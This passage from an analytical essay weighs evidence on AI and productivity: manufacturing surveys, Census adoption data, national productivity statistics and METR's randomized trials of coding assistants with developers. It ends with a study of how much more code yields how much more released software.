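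The best data on whether firms using AI follow such a curve come from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to ask plant managers about AI in 2021, then combined the answers with official records of output, staff and capital. A second dataset follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. Both datasets predate ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly machine vision, predictive maintenance and similar systems.

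Plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controlling for size, industry, other digital tools and management practices. In the second dataset, comparing each firm with itself over time gives a loss of around 2%.

Well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI, which would make the harm look smaller than it is. To correct for this, McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers cited a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. The estimated loss rose to 44%. That figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt depended on having the expertise. These were about 3% of the sample, and many had not digitised much of their information. Even for them, the figure is hard to take literally, because the corresponding estimate for profits is a loss of about $11 million, roughly the average plant's entire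 profit.

Unlike the firm in the ordering example, these plants seem to have suffered real losses. They held more half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, and about half of their estimated loss came from dropping management routines that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with ordinary employees.

The evidence for the upward part of the curve is weaker. Firms that used AI by 2017 and were still operating in 2021 had grown faster in sales, jobs and output per worker. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with roughly 2% higher growth in labour productivity over the period. But this comparison leaves out firms that failed, and firms with good prospects may have been more willing to try AI. McElheran and colleagues also could not tell when the gains overtook the losses.

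### Technologies that never paid off

The historical argument has a similar problem. The electric motor is a famous example because a productivity surge eventually followed, while technologies that never produced one, such as the airship, are rarely discussed in this context. No list exists of every technology that was expected to transform the economy but showed no gains after five years, so the share of these slow starters that eventually raised productivity is unknown.

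Even the list of successes is uncertain. Some economists count lasers, railways and the factory system as "general purpose technologies", the broadly useful inventions whose productivity gains are supposed to arrive after a lag. David and Wright worry that the concept is being applied too widely, since history may have been too short for so many separate revolutions. A historian can nearly always find some precedent in such a long list. In an earlier version of his essay, David (1989) also warned that the parallel between electricity and computers would have many limits if readers took it too literally.

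The simplest alternative explanation is that some technologies have small effects, as argued by Robert Gordon, who bet against Brynjolfsson on this decade's growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite him for the view that the promise of the new technologies is unfounded, in which case flat figures need no special explanation. The computer fits Gordon's account about as well as it fits the idea of a delayed effect, since the gains it eventually brought faded within about a decade, but electricity fits his account much less well.

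### Does the pattern carry over to AI?

According to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, placed AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet. Their argument rests on three stages, which Jotwell, a journal of reviews by law professors, illustrates with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Most of the progress so far has been invention. In his slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

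AI may spread faster than electric motors did because it is software. A factory owner had to wait for cheap power and then for the old building to wear out, whereas a programmer can install an agent in minutes and its maker can improve it overnight. An agent may also help a company adopt it by connecting itself to databases, rewriting old code that gets in its way and explaining the new system to staff. If agents can do those jobs well, better models will shorten the delay before productivity rises as well as increase the eventual gain.

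Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a technology is not the same as integrating it. They have a point, because the third cause of the electrical delay, the need to work out a new layout and reorganise people around it, applies to software too. A company can buy an agent for every programmer in a day and still take years to change who decides what to build and who is responsible when it fails.

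Narayanan and Kapoor go further in a newer paper, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), which describes software work as a sandwich of deciding what to make, executing it and delivering it. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, while the other two resist automation in a way that more capable models alone will not overcome. If they are right, the limit is lasting rather than a delay, and gains could level off even in companies that have finished reorganising.

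Critics doubt that electricity is the right comparison. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people moved to mental work when machines replaced physical labour, and asks what work will be left for people once machines replace mental labour too. A system that could do all of a person's job would also require less reorganisation, since it could take over the job as it stands. Current agents cannot do that, so electricity is a better precedent for them than for later systems.

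### Laboratories and ordinary firms

None of these precedents concerns a company that uses a technology it makes itself. The closest is the computer industry in Acemoglu and colleagues' data, where the makers gained far more than the users. But much of the makers' measured gain reflected better computers rather than better use of them, so the precedent is imperfect. There are still good reasons to expect a much shorter lag at an AI laboratory than at an ordinary firm.

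In the factory survey, about 43% of plant managers named cost as a barrier to using AI, 28% could not identify a use for it, 12% lacked expertise and 9% mentioned employees' attitudes. A plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, take this as a sign that organisational readiness is a key barrier.

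An AI laboratory has few of these problems. Much of its work is already code, its staff know the models better than any customer does, and they can use a new model before its release. If an agent keeps failing at a task, colleagues who train it can try to fix the problem. The leading laboratories are also young, and in the factory data the plants that lost productivity were mostly old ones with long-settled routines. Nobody has to convince a laboratory's staff that AI is worth paying for, although chips that run coding agents are not available for experiments.

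In the earlier lag example, an ordinary firm that takes two years to reach all its users and four to reorganise would see a little over a third of the full effect by November 2026, 21 months after the release of Claude Code. A laboratory that reaches everyone in three months and finishes reorganising in 12 would see the whole effect after a year. The laboratory's figures are guesses, but even if both periods were twice as long, most of the effect would be visible by month 21.

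Part of this delay starts again with each new agent. On the same assumptions, a laboratory would see only a quarter of the full effect of an agent that arrived three months ago. In late 2026, it can therefore learn a good deal from its records about the agents of 2025, but much less about those of summer 2026. Outsiders have to wait even longer, because faster research does not show up in public measures of AI progress until a new model has been trained, tested and released.

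## What do national statistics, company surveys and scientific output show so far?

Most of the figures in this debate describe ordinary firms, where any delay should be longest. They record how many firms use AI, whether managers notice a benefit and how much the economy produces per hour of work.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each firm on its panel answers once every twelve weeks. Until mid-November 2025, the survey asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. Since then it has asked about use "in any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025, and around 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Most of this apparent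 increase comes from the change in wording.

On the new question alone, the share of all employers using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that reproduces the Census series. The next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%, but by then the wording had changed again. An executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents, and the survey now uses that name with a note giving the old one. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers jumped from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey after the change. Nobody has established that the new name caused the jump, but the change in wording makes the apparent pause in adoption hard to interpret.

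An earlier pause in AI adoption also misled people. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which the largest firms seemed to be using AI less. By October 2026, their use was 40.7% on the new question, up from around 30% in February, according to Willison's update.

The headline share of firms using AI counts every firm equally, regardless of size. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Surveys of workers give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. Premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that programmers and AI researchers widely use coding assistants, can therefore be true even though about three-quarters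 of American employers do not report using AI. Because use is so uneven, national figures are also a poor measure of what the heaviest users have gained.

### How deeply they use it

A firm counts as an AI user in the Census data if it used AI at least once in two weeks, for any purpose. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, and found adoption "widespread but shallow". Most firms mainly bought subscriptions, and the typical firm had added little capital, unlike firms in earlier waves of technology.

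A Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme shows most clearly the gap between using AI and reorganising around it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. If the same share of AI users in the Census survey had done so, fewer than one in 20 American employers would have reorganised around AI. This estimate may be too high, because owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most to try new methods.

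Hours of use are low as well. In *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of executives in four countries, more than two-thirds used AI regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled an executive's speed during that time, it would save 1.5 hours, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week, and the firm would gain only if the executive used the saved time well.

### What executives have noticed

The most direct evidence on whether firms have benefited comes from the same survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which questioned nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

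This is good evidence against large gains at ordinary firms, since an executive might overlook a 1% rise in output per worker but would be unlikely to miss a 20% rise. It is much weaker evidence against large gains among programmers. If they make up 5% of a firm's staff and become 20% more productive, the firm as a whole gains about 1%, which few executives could distinguish from an ordinary good year. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* also reports answers collected between November 2025 and January 2026, when Claude Code was less than a year old. For most of the three years in question, the main AI tools were chatbots and autocomplete.

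The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% while cutting employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives' productivity forecast works out to a little under half a percentage point a year. Even if it held for the whole economy, detecting a gain of that size would take about 36 years of national data, under the simple assumptions used earlier for statistical power.

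There is some reason to doubt that executives can forecast AI's benefits. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, as reported by TechInformed, found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. Firms have, however, become good at predicting whether they will use AI. In the same paper, just over 20% expected at the end of 2025 to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were.

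Baslandze and colleagues also find what they call a productivity paradox, and suggest that revenue is arriving late. That is plausible, but like other arguments that the gains are delayed, it needs a date by which the gains should appear.

### The national productivity figures

American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before. The table gives average yearly growth in the private economy outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

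| Period | Labour productivity | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Revisions in November 2026 raised estimated growth in US output per hour to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, an article in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet. In the latest quarter, July to September 2026, output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6%. But Mutikani, in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, notes that quarterly figures are volatile and puts growth over the full year at 2.1%.

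Early in 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that AI's effect had become visible. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The official estimate was lower, at 2.1% in March (FloorDaily, *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025*, 2026) and 2.3% after a revision in November. Growth was still well above the 2007–2019 average, but it was slower than in 2024 and has not picked up since, although the share of firms using AI rose by about two-fifths in less than a year. The slowdown is too small to refute him, but the acceleration he based his claim on has yet to appear in the official series.

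Brynjolfsson is nonetheless well ahead in his bet with Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year this decade. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.2% since the end of 2019. For Gordon to win, growth would have to average less than about 1% a year from then until the end of 2029. But much of Brynjolfsson's lead comes from years when hardly any firms used generative AI.

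### Rival explanations

Data revisions are a serious alternative explanation for apparent surges in productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annualised 2.8%, then lowered the estimate to 1.8% within three weeks. For the first quarter of 2026, Quartz (2026) reports a cut from 0.8% to 0.3%. The second-quarter estimate was raised from 1.4% to 2.1%. Each of these revisions is larger than the 0.3 points a year that AI might plausibly be adding. A commentator writing on the day of a release can easily be explaining a surge that disappears when the figures are revised within the month.

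The business cycle may also explain the rise in productivity. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* describes growth as strengthening after instability in early 2025, and growth can rebound from a weak period without new technology. Employers have also been slow to hire. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose by 2.3% and hours worked by only 0.2%. AI could produce that pattern by letting firms do more with the same staff, but so could nervous employers who put off hiring and work their existing staff harder. In that case, the productivity gain will shrink when they start to hire again.

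A third explanation is that investment in AI, rather than its use, is raising output. Building a data centre adds to output immediately, whether or not the models that run there ever help anyone work faster. According to ColoradoBiz, economists said in early 2026 that AI investment was lifting output while hiring slowed.

Total factor productivity should help distinguish between these explanations, because it subtracts the contribution of extra capital. It grew by 0.8% in 2025, about half the rate of the year before. That counts against the idea that AI was already making the whole economy markedly more efficient. But the contribution of capital per hour worked also fell, from 1.1 to 0.9 percentage points, so the accounts don't show a surge driven by investment either. Both numbers are provisional. The Bureau estimates capital in the latest year from six broad types of asset, compared with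 90 for earlier years.

The series is also very noisy. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, shows total factor productivity growing by 3.9% in 2021, falling by 1.1% in 2022 and growing by 1.6% in 2023. The standard deviation of annual growth over the five years to 2025 is about 1.8 percentage points. The pandemic explains much of that variation, so the figure probably overstates the noise in a normal year.

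J-curve supporters can add that firms' hidden investment in new ways of working lowers the measured figure. This argument would be more convincing if firms were visibly investing, but the shallow, subscription-based use that Baslandze and colleagues describe suggests that many have hardly started.

### Why AI research barely registers

These disputes concern the whole economy, and AI research is a very small part of it. The 70% gain in the earlier example added less than a quarter of a percentage point a year to national growth, and statisticians routinely revise the annual figures by about that much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised the estimate for one year by 0.2 points, nine months after the bureau first published it.

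Even a precise series would miss most of what happens inside a laboratory. The Bureau builds its measure of research capital from what companies spend on research, adjusted for prices and depreciation. If a laboratory doubled its discoveries on the same budget, that measure would not change. The improvement would appear in the statistics only when better models raised the output of the company or its customers.

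Faster AI development might have little effect on national statistics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as finding ways to train models more cheaply, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could become much better at the narrow kind, and so speed up its own development, without becoming much more useful to a hospital or a building firm. It is unclear how likely this is, since recent models have tended to improve at many things at once.

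### Scientific papers

Research outside AI offers a closer comparison than national output does, and the figures there show a surge, at least in the number of papers. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi and colleagues examined about two million manuscripts that researchers had posted online between January 2018 and June 2024. They used a program to flag abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write, then compared the output of researchers who had started using such help with that of researchers who had not. Users posted about a third more manuscripts in physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences.

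Some of the difference may be a selection effect. Researchers with many results to write up have more reason to use a chatbot, and those who post many papers have more chances of being flagged. The method also detects help with writing rather than with research, and the data end before coding agents existed. Still, the gains were largest for scientists at Asian institutions, many of whom are not native English speakers, as one would expect if the models were removing a real obstacle.

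The evidence on quality is less encouraging. Before chatbots, papers written in more complex language were more likely to be published in a journal. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among manuscripts a language model had probably helped to write, those in more complex language were less likely to be published. Editors and referees could once use polished prose as a rough sign of the care behind a paper, because it took effort to write. Now that it takes little effort, they have lost that way of sorting a growing number of submissions.

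*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that also covers older kinds of AI. It draws on 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, going back decades before ChatGPT. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. These differences cannot be read as the effect of AI, because ambitious scientists in well-funded fields are more likely to use it. The range of topics scientists studied also shrank by almost 5% as AI spread, and this finding is harder to dismiss. AI works best where data are already plentiful, and it may be drawing people towards questions that many others are working on.

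Paper counts can rise without a rise in discoveries because they measure how much researchers write up. Suppose a group completes ten experiments a year and writes five papers about them. If a model halves the time it takes to write, the group can split the same experiments into eight papers, or write up weak results that it would once have left unpublished. It then publishes 60% more papers but has learned nothing more. If the group uses the saved hours to run an eleventh experiment, knowledge grows, but by 10% rather than 60%. Referees have no more time than before, so the extra papers may even delay good results from reaching readers.

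### Patents and drugs

Patents and new products should be better measures than papers, since somebody has to think them worth paying for. The most striking evidence of this kind is unusable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) claimed that an AI tool had led scientists at a large company to discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. Economists and journalists cited the result widely. In May 2025 MIT, where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the research.

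The data on drug development are firmer but sparse. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90% of the AI-discovered molecules that had finished the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, had succeeded. That is well above the industry's usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, the success rate was about 40%, close to the historical average. However, so few molecules had reached that phase that even a considerable improvement could have gone unnoticed.

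If the pattern holds, AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates, but helps less with the harder problem of knowing which biological process to target. It also cannot make patients respond sooner. A drug that enters trials today will usually need several more years of testing before a regulator can approve it, so approvals in 2026 are almost useless for judging how the AI tools of 2025 and 2026 have affected early-stage drug research.

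## Do coding assistants make developers faster, and how old were the tools that were tested?

Trials with developers largely avoid the delays and the averaging that make national statistics and company surveys hard to interpret. Researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare how long the work takes. The best-known trial found that AI made developers slower.

### METR's trial of early 2025

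*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. On average, their projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

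Defining the tasks before the coin flip avoided a problem with earlier studies, many of which counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting the same job into smaller pieces.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The outside experts whom Becker and colleagues asked were even further off, with the 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and the 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%.

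Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large, complicated code. The AI was unreliable and lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up. Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to explain the result, since developers who had used it before slowed down about as much.

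The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. The trial is therefore good evidence against the 20% saving the developers believed in, but weak evidence for a slowdown of any particular size. It also covers only one kind of work. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. This matters for AI research because people there often write small new programs to test an idea. METR (2025) called the finding a snapshot of early-2025 abilities in a specific setting.

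The economist Anders Humlum said in Fortune that the trial was a reminder that many real tasks "are not as easy as just typing into ChatGPT". That was reasonable for chatbots in the summer of 2025, but the trial cannot support the same claim about later tools.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had started to spread. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Some of the new developers worked on smaller and newer projects than those in the first trial.

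METR (2026) published the results in February. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), a speedup of about 1.22x. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change but exclude a doubling of speed, which would halve the time, at least on the tasks that developers submitted.

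People have misreported these numbers in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that announced an 18% productivity boost, which METR did not claim. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, although it went from 19% more time to 18% less. If the two estimates were independent and the effect of AI had not changed, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. So the evidence that AI became more helpful between the trials is stronger than the evidence that it saved time in the second. Even the improvement is uncertain, because only ten of the original sixteen developers came back, and they may have been the ones whom AI suited.

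METR says the data are "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. A growing share of developers would not take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

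Withholding even one such task can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours without AI and 4% less time with it, plus one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine ordinary tasks | 18 | 17.3 | 4% |
| The large task | 20 | 2 | 90% |
| All ten tasks | 38 | 19.3 | 49% |

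If the developer withholds the large task, the trial measures a saving of 4%, although AI has nearly doubled the developer's speed. METR's statistical method uses proportional changes and gives a long task little more weight than a short one, so it would give a saving of about 23% for all ten tasks, which is still almost six times the figure without the large task.

The example may exaggerate the loss, though, because without AI the developer might never have spent 20 hours on that task. In that case, AI added one finished job of uncertain value rather than saving 18 hours. METR also thinks withholding affects only a minority of tasks and developers, which limits the bias.

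TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how the missing work might have affected the result. The speed-up was 6% across the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled these better cases, TFD estimates a speed-up of about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure, but the estimate still extrapolates only from tasks that somebody was willing to risk doing by hand. If many of the missing tasks were like the 20-hour task, 20% is too low.

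Agents also make it hard to record how long a task takes. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. The first task took 20 minutes of the developer's attention but 70 minutes in total, and recording it as 70 would hide most of the gain.

The refusals show that developers value the tools, but not that the tools make them much faster. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But the developers in the first trial also valued their tools, even though the tools were slowing them down, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. People may refuse to give up AI because it makes work less tiring.

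In another February study, which did not require anyone to give up AI, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its staff had run in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, depending on the person. The staff member with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while everyone else was closer to one. A trial that assigns tasks one at a time could miss part of the speedup from working this way.

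METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on uplift because the language model's time estimates were usually longer than people's, and the transcripts leave out work done without Claude. Staff also gave Claude jobs that they would not otherwise have done. In a check on eight finished pieces of one person's work, such jobs made up about 47% of the time the work was estimated to take without AI.

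### What developers say about themselves

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. They reported median gains from AI of 3x in speed and 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. The median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected this to rise to 2.5 times in March 2027.

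METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, so it gives a rough check on such answers. The developers in that trial thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were working at about 0.84 times, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, their 1.4x to 2x would become roughly 0.9x to 1.3x, and even a reported doubling would be only a modest gain. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, however, and the survey asked about value, whereas the trial measured time.

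The developers in the trial were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But each of them did a given task only once, so they could not compare how long it took with and without AI. Some also said that AI made the work less effortful, and it is easy to mistake less effort for less time.

The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier error. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but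 METR puts little weight on this, partly because some people offered more than their entire pay. Staff polls at AI laboratories share most of these problems.

Self-reports could still be useful for tracking change if people exaggerate by about the same amount each time. The survey and METR's two trials give different estimates of the gain, but the survey results and the comparison between the trials both indicate that it grew after early 2025.

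### Other trials

Most earlier trials found that AI helped. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Sida Peng and three colleagues asked programmers to build a simple web server in JavaScript. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster, and the less experienced gained most. Becker and colleagues object that the task was unlike most software work and probably close to examples in the model's training data. They also cite a trial at Google that found a 21% speed-up. The engineers in that trial, according to *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), were 96 full-time employees working on a complex task typical of large companies.

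The largest body of evidence comes from three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports that developers with a tool that suggested code as they typed completed 26.08% more tasks. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. Marcus's figure of 26% for junior developers seems to come from the same research, where it is the average for all developers. The trials also have a weakness that METR avoided, because the number of finished tasks can rise when people divide their work into smaller tasks.

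Trials with agents are few and small. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) gave regular Copilot users realistic tasks using Copilot and OpenHands, an agent. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* reports that the 20 participants completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, and that those who succeeded needed about half as much active time with the agent. This is strong evidence that agents improved on earlier tools, but the study did not compare either tool with working without AI.

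In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines. The students with the agent worked faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students then extended their games with only the chatbot, most of the agent group's advantage disappeared.

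That suggests that some of the time saved today is lost later. An experiment by Borg (2025) with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals, did not find such a loss when different developers took over the code. One group added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and other developers later extended the result without AI. Their speed and code quality did not differ significantly between code written with AI and code written without it. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because Borg's second group had not written the code in either case and so had no understanding of it to lose, unlike programmers who maintain their own work.

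In Anthropic's own trial, reported by PPC Land, 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library, and those with AI were only marginally faster than those who wrote the code by hand. The AI group scored 50% on a quiz on the work, against 67% for the other group. Learning something new is a demanding test of an assistant, but researchers often have to do it.

### How old the tested tools were

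The table compares the models in these trials with the best ones around the time of publication. The time horizons are METR's, at a 50% success rate, mostly from its January 2026 table. METR has since lowered some of the recent figures by up to 20%, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

| Study | Tools | Field dates | Published | Result with AI | Horizon of tested model | Best measured horizon around publication |
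|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng's Copilot trial | Autocomplete | 2022 | 2023 | 56% faster | Under 4 minutes | About 4 minutes (GPT-4) |
| Three company trials (Exame) | Autocomplete | 2022–23 | 2026 | 26% more tasks | Under 4 minutes | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Becker and colleagues | Chat and early agents | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | 19% more time | Up to 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 3.6 hours (GPT-5, a month later) |
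| METR's follow-up | Agents | From August 2025 | February 2026 | 4% to 18% less time | Up to 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Balepur and colleagues | Agent using GPT-4.1 | Before July 2026 | July 2026 | Faster and more accurate than with a chatbot | No figure (model from April 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The only trial here that found a slowdown tested models with a horizon of an hour or less. Within about a year, the best model had a horizon at least 16 times as long. The follow-up tested much better tools, but those were also out of date by the time METR published the results. None of these trials tested a model released in 2026, and as of mid-November, METR's *Notes*, where it posts its less formal research, listed no newer trial with developers.

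Publication dates can hide how old the tested tools were. A reader who saw Exame's article in October 2026 could easily think it was about current tools, but the trials had ended before most programmers had heard of agents. The same month, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) summarised the controlled evidence on coding speed with two trials, Peng's from 2023 and METR's from 2025. Economists have only begun to study agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), a study of public code written with Claude Code, presents itself as bringing this second generation of tools into economics.

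The 56% and 26% gains come from even older tools than METR's slowdown does, so the age of the tools doesn't justify dismissing only the bad results. Excluding all the superseded tools would leave no trial evidence about the models of 2026, only self-reports and company records.

Long horizons are also an unreliable guide to how much time a model saves. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. A year earlier, Becker and colleagues saw that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for the projects in their trial, but left out documentation or important tests. A person then has to finish the job, which can take most of the time on a project with strict standards.

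Sceptics can also point out that people dismissed results for earlier tools in the same way, by saying that newer models might do better. Developers and experts expected the models of early 2025 to save 24% to 39% of the time, but METR found that they slowed the work down. A newer model was already available when METR published that result. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* observed that month that Claude 4 might be different, "Or might not be." Trials take months to run and write up, and new models arrive faster than that, so if each new model invalidated the evidence about the last one, no trial could ever count against coding assistants.

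People who said in July 2025 that better models would help were partly right, since METR's estimate for the returning developers moved from a slowdown to a speed-up. But the improvement was much smaller than the rise in the models' measured abilities. Between the two trials, the horizon of the best available model grew about fivefold, while the time tasks took with AI, relative to without it, fell by about 31%. If another fivefold rise brought the same proportional improvement, tasks would take about 43% less time with AI than without, an uplift of nearly 1.8x. That would be a large gain in coding speed, though still far from tenfold. This projection is a rough guess from two noisy estimates, and the second probably understates the speed-up because developers kept some tasks out of the trial.

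## Why does much more code yield only a little more software?

Trials with developers measure how long a task takes, but somebody also has to review, test and release the code before anyone can use the program. The largest study to follow AI's effect through these steps found that developers wrote many times more code after adopting AI but released only about 30% more software.

### From lines of code to releases

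*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combined their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used GitHub Copilot and with traces that other agents leave in public projects. It compared autocomplete with supervised agents, which edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents, which take on a task and return a pull request.

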